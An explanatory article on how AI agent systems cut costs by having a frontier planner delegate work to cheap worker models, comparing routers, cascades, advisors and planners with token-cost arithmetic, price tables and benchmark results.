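# Frontier planners and cheap worker models in AI research

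## What planner and worker models are, and what each costs

An AI system that works through a long task can use several language models, whose prices can differ by a factor of about fifty. One way to spend less is to have an expensive model direct the work and hand parts of it to cheap ones.

Suppose a researcher wants to add a penalty term to a language model's training loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are and that training reduces. The code base has several hundred files. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time, writes a few lines of instructions for a small model. They tell it to find the function that computes the loss, list the places that call it, and name the tests that cover it, without changing anything. The answer must be under 150 words and include file paths and line numbers. The small model searches the code,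 opens a dozen files, runs one test and sends back five lines. The frontier model reads them, opens only the function that computes the loss, and makes the edit itself.

Gu and Lin built a system that works this way and tested it on software repair and document search (*Delegent*, 2026). The system cut the expensive model's bill on long coding tasks by about two thirds.

Language models read and write *tokens*, units of text about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one, and companies such as OpenAI charge by the token. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper in PDF at about 125,000. Gu and Lin's short definition of an *agent* is a model using tools in a loop. The model uses a tool by writing a *tool call*, a request for the surrounding software (the *harness*) to open a file, run a test or search the web, and the harness sends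 back the output. The model's *context* is everything it reads at a given step, from the first instructions through the history to the latest tool output.

The *planner* is the model in charge. It divides the work, makes the design decisions and accepts or rejects results. A *worker* is a model instance that receives one bounded subtask and returns a result, and here it usually runs on a cheaper model than the planner. The *brief* is the planner's written instructions to the worker. In Gu and Lin's coding runs, one planner wrote briefs of about 45 words and another wrote briefs of about 130. The *report* is what the worker returns, usually without the full record of its steps. This kind of delegation is one of four common arrangements. The others are routers, which pick a model before work starts; cascades, which try a cheap model first; and advisors, which a cheaper model in charge can consult.

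### Why a long run is expensive

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness must send the whole context every time. On the first call, the model receives its instructions, the tool definitions and the task, and responds with a tool call. The harness runs the tool, adds the call and its output to the context, and sends everything again. By the hundredth call, the model is reading ninety-nine earlier exchanges to choose one more action. *FlowPlan* (2026) describes how, across the common coding agents, token use grows with both the number of calls and the amount of context each call repeats.

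Let the first prompt hold *s* tokens, let each step add *d* more, and let the run take *n* steps. The total number of input tokens is then

*n* · *s* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If the first prompt has 10,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the prompt at step 100 has 109,000 tokens, but the model has processed 5.95 million in total. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the total to 21.9 million, nearly four times as many.

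Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured the effect on 500 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents, with eight models and four runs per issue. A run used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and input tokens drove the cost. Input grows quadratically when each step adds a similar amount, though they call the growth exponential. Fixing bugs is a narrower job than research, but the arithmetic depends only on the loop, which is the same for an agent that sets up and runs experiments.

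*Prompt caching* removes most of this cost. The provider temporarily stores its processed form of the prompt and charges less for that part when the next call begins with the same text. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price on most of its models, a twentieth on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2, the company's top model. OpenAI's terms, as the developer Simon Willison quoted them in June 2026, included the same 1.25-times price for storing text, a 90% discount on reading it and a minimum storage time of 30 minutes.

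If the model writes 250 of the 1,000 tokens added at each step of the 100-step run, and tool output makes up the rest, the run would cost $48.60 without caching and $3.26 with it at Fable 5.2's list prices. The $3.26 consists of $1.09 for 109,000 new input tokens, $1.17 for re-reading 5.84 million cached tokens, and $1.00 for 25,000 output tokens.

A deeper cache discount shrinks the share of the bill that goes to re-reading. For this run, re-reading makes up 36% of the cached bill at Fable's rate, but would make up 69% at the older rate of a tenth. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and concludes that accumulated context and cache reads account for most of the cost of agent runs. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites telemetry from the firm Vantage in which input makes up about 85% of a typical session's cost. These findings may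 overstate input's share of the cost on the newest models. The discount lowers the bill but not the number of tokens the model processes, as *FlowPlan* notes.

Caches expire, too, which probably matters more in research than in bug fixing. A planner that checks on a training job every two hours loses its cache between checks. With a context of 109,000 tokens, each check then costs about a dollar on Fable 5.2, compared with two cents if the cache were still in place. These figures are calculated from the price list, and a real system could avoid some of the cost by having a cheap worker or a plain script watch the job.

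Short reports save money because whatever enters the planner's context usually stays there and adds to the cost of every later step. If the planner opens a 125,000-token research paper at step 10 of the 100, the run costs about $3.50 more, which exceeds the cost of everything else combined. If a worker reads the paper instead and reports in 150 words, the brief and the report add about two cents to the planner's cost, and the worker's cost is extra. Delegating the reading is worthwhile only if the planner can do without the rest of the paper.

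### List prices

The table gives list prices in November 2026, in dollars per million tokens, for a frontier model, a mid-priced model and a small open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone can run it). The first two sets of prices come from Anthropic. The third is the rate Gu and Lin give for Chutes, a company that rents out the model. The last column applies each set of prices to the cached 100-step run.

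| | Input | Cached input | Output | 100-step run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (frontier) | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $3.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (mid-priced) | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $1.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B-FP8 (small, open-weight) | $0.039 | $0.0039 | $1.25 | $0.06 |
| Fable price ÷ Sonnet price | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| Fable price ÷ Qwen price | 205 | 51 | 32 | 56 |

The price ratio between two models depends on the mix of tokens a job uses. Fable 5.2 costs 205 times as much as the small Qwen model for fresh input but only 32 times as much for output, so the gap is widest for a worker that reads a lot and writes little. The gap narrows for a worker that reasons at length, because reasoning tokens count as output. Fable's headline price is four times Sonnet's, but its price for cached reading is only twice Sonnet's. A long run consists mostly of cached reading, so the whole run costs about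 three times as much with Fable.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model and Sol as its efficient model for everyday work. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Astra at $8 and $40 and Sol at $2 and $10, the same prices as Fable and Sonnet respectively. But Astra's cached input costs $0.40, twice Fable's rate, and that difference alone would bring the cost of the 100-step run to $4.43.

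Small closed models compete with the open-weight Qwen. Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each cost $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) reported Luna's launch in September. Both models cost more than Qwen on Chutes for input and less than half as much for output. Haiku's rates rise fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which is a good reason to give a Haiku worker a narrow subtask. An open-weight model can also run on one's own hardware. Gu and Lin ran Qwen on local graphics processors (GPUs) and counted only the planner's cost in their main figures.

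Their planner in those experiments was GPT-6.1-Sol, priced at $2 and $10, so the model they call "frontier" is in the table's middle price tier. With a more expensive planner, each token handed to a worker would save more money, though the planner may hand over fewer tokens.

These figures go out of date quickly. Anthropic cut the input and output prices of its top model by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and 5.2, and Google announced that Gemini 4 Carbon would double in price on 1 December.

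### Price per token and cost per finished task

The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks models, found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task on its index at the highest effort setting, against $3.14 for Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached reading by three quarters between the two releases. The newer model wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens. Effort settings matter as much as the choice of model. Fable 5.1 wrote eleven times as many output tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, and its second-highest setting came within a point of its best score for $1.04 less per task.

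Cost per task sometimes tracks list price. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives Artificial Analysis figures in which GPT-6.2 Astra costs $4.00 per task and Sol $1.01, almost exactly their price ratio, for scores of 62 and 57. Between companies, the two measures can differ widely. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI claims that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, though the two have the same list prices for input and output. OpenAI's own comparison set Fable at maximum effort against Astra one setting lower, and Fable's score left out nine of the 122 tasks. The gap at matched settings could be much smaller.

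Bai and colleagues found such differences under more even conditions, on models that are now a generation or more old. On the same issues, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. The gap persisted on the 230 issues that every model solved, so harder problems do not explain it. Some models open and edit the same files more often. A single model's most expensive run on an issue also typically cost twice as much as its cheapest.

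Failed attempts also add to the cost. When Gu and Lin had the small Qwen model attempt 30 long coding tasks alone, it solved five, so its cost per solved task was six times its cost per attempt, not counting the cost of checking which five were correct. A still smaller model, MiniCPM5-2B, solved none, so no price would make it worth using alone on these tasks.

Cutting tokens does not reliably lower the cost either. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool output raised the cost by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and rereading it. A worker's report that omits what the planner needs could have the same effect.

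The cost of a finished task is harder to measure in research than in any of these benchmarks, because an experiment can run to completion and still give a misleading result, whereas a coding test ends when the patch passes or fails. If a worker's mistake spoils a training run, the wasted GPU time may also cost far more than the tokens.

### The stages of a research project

The edit to the training loss was one step in a longer piece of work. A project of that kind has roughly six stages:

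1. **Choosing a question.** The researcher decides, say, to ask whether the penalty term makes a model memorise less of its training text, and whether the answer would matter to anyone.
2. **Designing an experiment.** This means picking the comparison, the model sizes, the number of repeated runs, and the result that would count against the idea.
3. **Writing code.** The new term goes into the loss function, and the training and evaluation scripts have to accommodate it.
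4. **Running and monitoring jobs.** Someone or something launches the training runs, watches for crashes and for a loss that climbs when it should fall, and restarts what has died.
5. **Analysing results.** The logs become averages, error bars and plots.
6. **Judging what they show.** A difference between two curves may be an effect of the penalty, or chance, or a bug.

Researchers don't always follow these stages in order, and a strange plot at the fifth often leads them to return to the third. Gu and Lin's coding experiments are mainly relevant to the third stage, and their search experiments to the reading that informs the first two. Their benchmarks had hidden tests or known answers, but no such check exists for whether a research question was worth asking. It is still an open question which of this work a project with a planner and workers can give to cheaper models without lowering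 the quality of the final result, and where doing so fails.

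## Choosing between routing, escalation, advice and delegation

Routers, cascades, advisors and frontier planners differ in which model is in charge and in what determines that a task needs the stronger model. A router picks a model in advance, and that model does the whole task. In a cascade, a check on the cheap model's result determines whether to pass the task to the stronger one, a step known as *escalation*. A cheap model with an advisor stays in charge of the task and chooses when to consult the stronger model. A frontier planner is itself the stronger model, and it chooses what to delegate to cheap models.

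A researcher can use routing, escalation, advice or delegation to add a penalty term to a training loss. Suppose the evaluation script calls the same loss function as the training script. A penalty added inside that function passes every test but also raises the evaluation loss, so the researcher can no longer compare the new model with the old one.

### Routers

A router chooses a model based on little more than the request. It would probably send "Add a penalty term to the training loss" to the cheap model, because the request is short and describes a small edit. The request doesn't mention that two scripts share the loss function.

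Researchers designed the early routers for single chatbot questions, whose difficulty is mostly apparent from the question itself. Hybrid LLM (Ding et al., 2024) trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether a small model's answer would be about as good as a large model's. An adjustable threshold set how many questions went to the large model, so users could trade quality for lower cost without retraining. RouteLLM (Ong et al., 2024) learned from people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. It estimated the probability that people would prefer the strong model's answer, and used that model when the probability passed a threshold.

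MASRouter, a later router, combines four or five models on each question and picks their roles and pattern of collaboration from a fixed menu, while RouterDC still sends each question to the one model that suits it best. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) compares both with a small model trained to direct larger ones. The small model scored higher than either router on all four sets of test questions. It cost less to run than MASRouter but more than RouterDC.

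In a multi-step task, a model's value at one step depends on what the other models do with its output. Hua, Karne and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report*, therefore test whole assignments of models to roles on a small set of tasks with known answers. Nine candidate models and two roles give 81 combinations, and a third role would give 729. Across their benchmarks, the most expensive combination cost 13 to 32 times as much as the cheapest one of similar accuracy. Their search method found near-optimal combinations with 62–76% less testing than trying every combination. A research group could do the same for jobs where it can write down the right answers, such as finding the function that computes the loss, but it would struggle to collect enough solved examples of deciding whether a penalty term works.

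Switching models between steps of a long run has a further cost. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, points out that a prompt cache belongs to one model, so a new model has to process the whole context again. Moving the previous section's 109,000-token context to Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $1.09 before any output. Martin suggests switching when the harness is about to shorten the history, since that breaks most of the cache anyway. Otherwise, it is best for the router to choose a model once, at the start.

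### Cascades and their cost

In a cascade, the cheap model writes the patch for the penalty term and the harness runs the tests. If a test fails, the frontier model takes over. Here the tests pass, so the cascade accepts a patch that will spoil the experiment. A better check would run the new code on a previously saved model and confirm that its evaluation loss had not changed. This check takes seconds to run, but someone has to think of it beforehand.

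FrugalGPT, which Chen, Zaharia and Zou published in 2023, set the pattern for escalation by arranging several models in a sequence. A small trained model scores how reliable each answer looks, and the system either returns the answer or moves on to the next model. Labelled examples and a budget determine the order of the models and the passing scores. In AutoMix, by Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, the small model checks its own answer several times, which replaces the specially trained scorer. A separate component then decides whether to escalate, allowing for the unreliability of these self-checks.

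The expected cost of a cascade with two models is

*c_w* + *c_v* + *e* · *c_f*,

where *c_w* is the cost of the worker's attempt, *c_v* the cost of the check, *c_f* the cost of a frontier run, and *e* the share of tasks that escalate. If an attempt costs 0.10, a check 0.05 and a frontier run 1, and 40% of tasks escalate, the total is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.55. The cascade saves 45%. It stops paying when

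*e* = 1 − (*c_w* + *c_v*)/*c_f*,

which is 0.85 at these costs.

A perfect router would do the same tasks for 0.46, because it would never pay for a check or a failed attempt by the cheap model. The extra 0.09 is the cost of seeing the cheap model's work before deciding whether to escalate, and for agent tasks it will often be worth it.

The formula leaves out quality. Suppose the worker is right on 60% of tasks, and the check rejects 10% of its correct results and accepts 15% of its wrong ones. The escalated share is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.40, as before, but 6% of all tasks end with a wrong result that passed the check. A check that accepted everything would lower the cost to 0.15 but leave 40% of the results wrong. Reports of a cascade's saving should therefore include the share of wrong results it lets through.

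The worker also has to succeed often enough for a cascade to save money. A small Qwen model solved five of Gu and Lin's 30 long coding tasks, so even with a perfect check it would escalate the other 25, a share of 0.83. At the example's costs, the cascade would save less than 2%. A much cheaper worker would move the break-even escalation share closer to 1, but frontier runs would still make up most of the bill.

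In research, checking a patch can cost more than running the models. If the only way to test it is a trial training run, that might use $5 of GPU time, compared with $3.26 for the previous section's frontier run. When the project needs that trial run whichever model writes the patch, the only extra checking cost comes from repeating the run after an escalation. A failed attempt can also leave half-finished edits, so the harness should restore the original files before the frontier model starts.

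*Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (Nambiar, 2026) describes a recent method that builds on these systems. On a banking benchmark, Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model's weaknesses and, in one configuration, passed difficult situations to a larger model. His cost figures exclude the developer's time. The method also needs a way to tell successful runs from failed ones, which research often lacks.

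### A cheap model with an advisor

With an advisor, the cheap model would open the loss function, read a few files around it and ask for guidance before editing. If the model had already opened the evaluation script, the advisor would probably notice the shared function. Otherwise, the most useful advice would be to find every caller.

Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation describes the company's version of this arrangement. The cheap model sends an empty request, and Anthropic's server gives the advisor the entire transcript, including the instructions, tool definitions and all tool results so far. The advisor cannot use tools. It typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, most of them reasoning that the server discards. The cheap model receives 400 to 700 tokens of advice and continues its work.

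The advisor reads the whole transcript on each call, so late calls cost more than early ones. The previous section's 100-step run costs $1.11 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $3.26 on Fable 5.2. Adding one call at step 10 to an advisor at Fable 5.2's prices costs about $0.22. Calls at steps 10, 50 and 100 together add $1.69 and bring the total to $2.80, or 86% of the cost of using Fable for everything. Caching the advisor's copy of the transcript lowers the total to about $2.41 if the cache lasts between calls. These figures assume that the run stays the same length. According to Anthropic, advice on coding tasks pays for itself when it reduces the number of steps.

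The cheap model also has to detect when it needs help. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, ran into this problem in a trial it called "smart friend" (Yan, 2026, *Multi-Agents*). The company put SWE-1.5, a fast model below the frontier, in charge and let it consult Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pair was fast and cheap and closed a small part of the performance gap, but SWE-1.5 failed to identify problems beyond its ability or form useful questions about them.

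As partial remedies, Cognition's engineers sent the stronger model a full copy of the context and steered SWE-1.5 toward broad questions that left the stronger model to determine what mattered. When the context lacked an important file, the stronger model tended to make up a theory, so it needed instructions to have SWE-1.5 read the file and query it again. Yan writes that the successor, SWE-1.6, does better but is still not good enough. The arrangement worked well between frontier models, where one consulted another that was better at a particular task, such as debugging or writing tests. Yan gives no scores for any of these pairings, so the size of the gains is unknown.

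Anthropic's advisor request is empty, so the cheap model doesn't have to decide what to ask, but it still has to decide when. According to the documentation, cheap models consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. A reminder after the first turn raised the pass rate of Claude Haiku, the company's smallest model, by about 7 percentage points, but had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly lowered the pass rate of the larger Opus. On tasks where the model would normally have first asked at turn 7 or later, a reminder at turn 2 was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the model asked before it had found anything worth discussing.

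One way to work around a cheap model's poor judgement is to fix in advance when it must consult the advisor. Anthropic offers an instruction for Haiku that requires it to consult the advisor before it first changes a file, however small the edit. A close variant raised Haiku's pass rate on an internal coding test by about 7.5 points but lowered its score on a web browsing test by about 4 points. For a research project, the equivalent would be a rule to consult the advisor before any change to evaluation code and before any training run above a set budget. The cheap model can follow such a rule without knowing whether the case is hard, and the rule would have caught the penalty term before it was added to the shared function.

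Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) gives test results for models that the company has since replaced. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 software problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher with an Opus 4.6 advisor than alone, and cost 11.9% less per task. But Sonnet used extended thinking only when it worked alone, and only the run with the advisor had Anthropic's special instructions. Some of the saving, and perhaps some of the gain, may come from those differences. On BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with the advisor. Haiku with the advisor scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone and cost 85% less.

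### A frontier planner with workers

A frontier planner would have a worker list every place that calls the loss function. The list would include the evaluation script, so the planner would add the penalty in the training script and leave the shared function unchanged. If the worker missed the evaluation script, the planner would make the same mistake as the cheap model did in the cascade, and the work would cost more.

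Each worker has its own context. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a planner that can either delegate tasks and read the reports, or write a program that runs many agents in the background and combines their results. Minions, which Narayan and colleagues published in 2025, took the second approach to answering questions about long documents. A frontier model that has not read the document writes code to split it into pieces and attach a simple question to each. A small model on the user's own computer answers these questions in parallel, and the frontier model combines the answers or requests another round. In a simpler version, the two models just chatted, and the small one had trouble with long texts and multi-step instructions.

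Anthropic has promoted both the advisor and the planner with Claude Fable 5, including in a July session, *Building on the Claude Platform* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports figures from the company's developer team. With Sonnet 5 in charge and consulting Fable 5 about once per task, the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance on SWE-bench Pro, a test of demanding software tasks, at 63% of the cost. With Fable 5 as planner and Sonnet 5 as workers, the system reached 96% of Fable 5's solo performance on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost.

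The cost per solved task is therefore about 68% of Fable's with the advisor and 48% with the planner. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show that planners save more than advisors. A web search splits into independent lookups far more easily than a software repair does. Anthropic also sells both models and chose which tests to publish. The figures omit Sonnet 5's results on its own, so readers can't tell how much the second model contributed.

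Running the frontier model at a lower effort setting also saves money, without a second model. Martin reports that on the hardest 50 tasks of a coding benchmark, Fable 5 scored 30.9% at $19.00 per task on its highest setting and 11.5% at $5.35 on its lowest. On an easier benchmark, the score might drop only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* adds that stronger models often need fewer turns, and that starting with a small model makes it harder to tell a weak model from a faulty set-up. Long runs on the frontier model alone have become cheaper since Fable 5, because cached reading now costs a fifth as much, so either arrangement may save less today than it did in July.

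Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report independent figures in *AORCHESTRA*, whose planner does none of the task itself. For each subtask, the planner writes an instruction, selects the relevant context and tools, and picks a model. They tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. Gemini 3 Flash served as both planner and worker in one set-up and ran as an ordinary single agent in another.

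| | Correct on GAIA | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 49.1% | $0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash planner, Gemini 3 Flash workers | 80.0% | $0.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash planner, DeepSeek V3.2 workers | 67.9% | $0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B planner, Gemini 3 Flash workers | 57.0% | $0.36 |
| Qwen3-8B planner after training, Gemini 3 Flash workers | 68.5% | $0.68 |

Delegation made the system much more accurate than the single agent, but eleven times as expensive. Whether it saves money depends on what it is compared with. Switching to cheaper workers cut the planner system's cost by 82% and its accuracy by 12 points, but the system still cost twice as much as the single agent. Part of the accuracy gain may come from doing more work per question. Given three tries, the single agent found a correct answer to 66% of the questions, for perhaps 21 cents per question, though someone would have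 to recognise which answer was right.

The arrangements can be combined. Ruan and colleagues let the planner choose among several models for each subtask, so it also routed work to its own workers. This system got 72.1% right at a cost of $0.70. After another model had revised the planner's instructions over five rounds, using past runs, the system got 75.2% right at $0.57. The revisions relied on known answers, as Hua and colleagues' search does.

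### Does the planner have to be the strongest model?

The GAIA figures suggest that using a cheaper planner is a poor way to save money. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with the small Qwen3-8B as planner lowered accuracy by 23 points. Training on 2,000 examples of Gemini's own planning recovered half of the loss, but the trained model also made many more attempts, and the cost rose to $0.68. A strong planner with cheaper workers reached almost the same accuracy at a fifth of the cost. The workers process most of the tokens, so most of the cost remains even with a cheap planner. These results come from one benchmark, and DeepSeek V3.2 is far larger than Qwen3-8B, so the comparison is only a rough one.

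Nielsen and colleagues at Sakana AI got a much better result with a small model in charge. Their Conductor has 7 billion parameters and directs seven larger models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each question, it writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a model, an instruction in ordinary language and the earlier answers the model can read. The researchers trained the Conductor by trial and error on 960 problems, with the highest reward when the final answer was correct. It averaged 77.3% across seven benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general reasoning, compared with 74.8% for GPT-5, the best single model.

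The model mostly learned how to write instructions. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter version, which learned to pick the same workers as the larger one. The larger one still scored higher, which they attribute to its better instructions.

The Conductor doesn't save money in the way a frontier planner with cheap workers does, because it gives most of its steps to the three strongest models in the pool. It is a small model that divides the work, and its workers make the design decisions that a planner would normally make. In one published example, it assigns one model to devise an algorithm and another to implement it. In its basic form, it writes the whole plan before it has any results and returns the last worker's answer without reviewing it. That is enough for a self-contained question with a known answer, but a research plan usually has to change after the first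 experiment.

A strong model can also plan badly by doing too much itself. Hua and colleagues tested pairs of planner and solver on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The system answered 31.7% of the questions correctly with Claude Opus 4.6 in both roles, and 74.3% with the small Ministral 3 8B as planner and Opus as solver. As planner, Opus often answered from memory before the solver could use its search tools. A harness might fix this without a weaker planner by refusing any answer that arrives before a worker has reported. But the result shows that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it delegates, so it makes sense to test several planners with the intended workers.

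Research favors a strong planner because the planner has to design experiments and judge their results. A trained small model can probably send out routine jobs, such as a literature search or a batch of evaluation runs, but design and judgment are harder to train for because there is no answer key to supply the reward. If a small model is in charge, it should pass those decisions to a stronger one, as in the Conductor.

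### Which arrangement suits which task

| Arrangement | In charge | Who decides that the stronger model is needed | Suits | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Whichever model the router picks | The router, before work starts | Many short, similar requests, such as labelling model outputs | The difficulty only shows up in the code or the data |
| Cascade | The cheap model, then the frontier model if the check fails | The check | Jobs with a cheap, reliable check, such as a script that must reproduce a known number | Most attempts fail, or the check needs a costly training run |
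| Cheap model with an advisor | The cheap model | The cheap model, or a fixed rule about when to ask | Long, mostly mechanical work with a few important choices, such as porting an evaluation to a new code base | The cheap model doesn't see its own mistakes and no rule makes it ask |
| Frontier planner with workers | The frontier model | Nobody has to, since the planner chooses what to hand down | Work that needs judgement throughout but contains a lot of reading, searching or routine runs | The task is short, or the planner would have to reread everything the workers read |

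## Deciding which steps cheap models should do

A frontier planner must choose which steps to hand to its workers. For the penalty term, a worker could find the code that calls the loss function, write the new code, or test it. Finding the code that calls the function is *investigation*, which gathers facts before a decision. Writing the new code is *implementation*, and testing it is *verification*, which looks for faults in finished work.

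Two experiments from 2026 had seemingly conflicting results on whether cheap models should do the implementation. In one, cheap models wrote code for a strong planner, and the result was slightly worse than the strong model's own work. In the other, cheap models wrote a complete working database, and the project cost about a quarter as much as when the strong model worked alone. The models rebuilt existing software in both experiments, so neither tested research directly.

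### Delegating one stage at a time

Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, used ProgramBench, a set of 200 tasks in which agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The programs range from small command-line tools to the video converter FFmpeg. Agents receive the documentation and a copy of the program that they may run but not take apart. Hidden tests compare the new program's behavior with the original's and produce a score, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

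The planner in the main runs was GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three OpenAI models in the study. Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, Terra cost $2 and $12, and Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20. The planner could start up to five workers, and each worker saw only its own subtask.

The researchers told the planner to delegate only investigation, only implementation, only verification, or all three, and to do the rest itself. For comparison, Sol also worked alone, with the same advice to investigate, implement and verify. Each set-up ran three times on all 200 tasks. (Samway and colleagues call investigating workers "planners", but here the planner is always the model in charge.)

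| Stage the Sol planner delegated | Score with Sol workers | Cost per task | Score with Luna workers | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sol alone) | 57.7 | $0.38 | – | – |
| Investigation | 63.6 | $1.24 | 60.5 | $0.50 |
| Implementation | 59.3 | $0.84 | 56.3 | $0.45 |
| Verification | 59.1 | $1.15 | 58.1 | $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2 | $2.55 | 58.1 | $0.72 |

In these runs, the planner kept working while its workers ran. A second set, in which it waited for them, gave similar scores.

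Samway and colleagues report that teams made up entirely of strong models cost three to seven times as much as one agent. Delegating all three stages cost twice as much as delegating investigation alone and scored no higher. In the runs where the planner waited, it delegated about 800 times across the 200 tasks before anyone wrote code and another 830 times afterwards, but the later delegations didn't raise the score.

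To compare the stages, the researchers divided each team's gain by its added cost:

(*R_team* − *R_solo*) / (*C_team* − *C_solo*),

where *R* is the mean score and *C* the total cost of the 200 tasks. With Sol workers and a waiting planner, investigation gained 3.8 points per added $100, or per 50 cents a task. No other choice gained more than 2.4, and delegating everything gained 1.4.

Replacing the Sol investigators with Luna kept 47.5% of the all-Sol team's gain for 13.9% of its added cost. The team with Luna investigators gained 2.8 points for an extra 12 cents, while the all-Sol team gained 5.9 points for an extra 86 cents. Luna implementers lowered the score to 1.4 points below Sol alone and still raised the cost. Luna verifiers added 0.4 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

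Some of the ratios make the results look more dramatic than they are. Samway and colleagues calculate that a dollar spent on Luna investigators gained 13 times as much as a dollar spent on Sol investigators. That figure comes from the runs in which the planner waited, where Luna added only about 2 cents to the cost of a task. In the runs in the table, the ratio was about 3.4. The harm from Luna implementers was also small, though it appeared in both sets of runs.

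The cheapest large improvement came from giving a single agent better instructions. Sol alone scored 52.1 at $0.24 with no advice on how to organize its work. Telling it to investigate, implement and verify added 5.6 points for another $0.14. A team of Sol investigators then added about as much again for a further $0.86. Any test of delegation should therefore give the single agent instructions as good as the team's.

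### Why investigation gained the most

Samway and colleagues conclude that cheap workers do well when they collect information for a strong planner, and badly when they produce code that the planner must integrate. Their figures suggest that this is because help with investigation is worth more, rather than because cheap workers are better at it. Replacing Sol workers with Luna lowered the score by nearly the same amount in investigation (3.1 points) and implementation (3.0). But Sol workers had added almost 6 points in investigation and less than 2 in implementation, so switching to Luna still left a gain in investigation but not in implementation.

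The effect of team size supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave Sol 2, 4, 8 or 16 Luna workers, running each set-up once. When the workers were investigators, the score rose with each increase in team size, by 2.2 points in total. Each investigator ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams gathered more information. The team of sixteen made 109 test runs and wrote reports totalling 75,000 characters, while Sol still wrote essentially all the code.

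Scores stopped improving at four workers. Extra implementers brought no new information, since the planner just divided the same plan into smaller pieces, and the average brief shrank from 1,400 characters to 400. Each implementer ran the original program about once. Luna's share of the code edits rose from 54% to 85%, but in its final check the planner still ran the original program only five or six times, whether it was joining two pieces or sixteen. Many of these programs may also have been too small to divide, since GPT-5.6 agents working alone typically put the whole program in one file.

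Gains from verifiers also leveled off at four workers. In larger teams, each verifier received a shorter brief and made fewer checks, and the planner made fewer corrections in response to the verifiers' reports.

The team with sixteen Luna investigators came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. The comparison appears to be with the all-Sol team that delegated every stage, which cost $2.55 per task. The all-Sol team that delegated only investigation scored slightly higher and cost $1.24 per task, so the saving against that team would be nearer 40%.

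The planner's strength mattered more than the number of workers. With Luna workers, replacing a Luna planner with Terra raised the score by 20.9%, and replacing Terra with Sol raised it by another 15.4%. A Terra planner with Luna workers still scored about 10% below Sol alone. The effect of cheap implementers also depended on the planner. With Luna implementers, Terra scored about a point higher than it did alone, while Luna scored 2 to 3 points lower. The gap in strength between planner and worker therefore can't fully explain the harm.

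These results may not hold for other model families, and the result for cheap investigators under a strong planner comes from GPT-5.6 alone. Outside GPT-5.6, Samway and colleagues tested only teams made up of a single model, some on just 30 tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated, even when told to. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash delegated readily but gained nothing. Opus 4.8 gained 5.9 points at 2.3 times its solo cost.

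The best stage to delegate also changed with the task. In Commit0-Lite, agents rebuild 16 Python libraries from a skeleton that lists the files and empty functions, with the unit tests supplied. Agents therefore have little to discover but many separate functions to fill in. Implementation was the most effective single stage to delegate in eight of the ten set-ups tested on this benchmark. The evidence is weak because each set-up ran once and Sol already had a perfect score on 12 of the 16 libraries.

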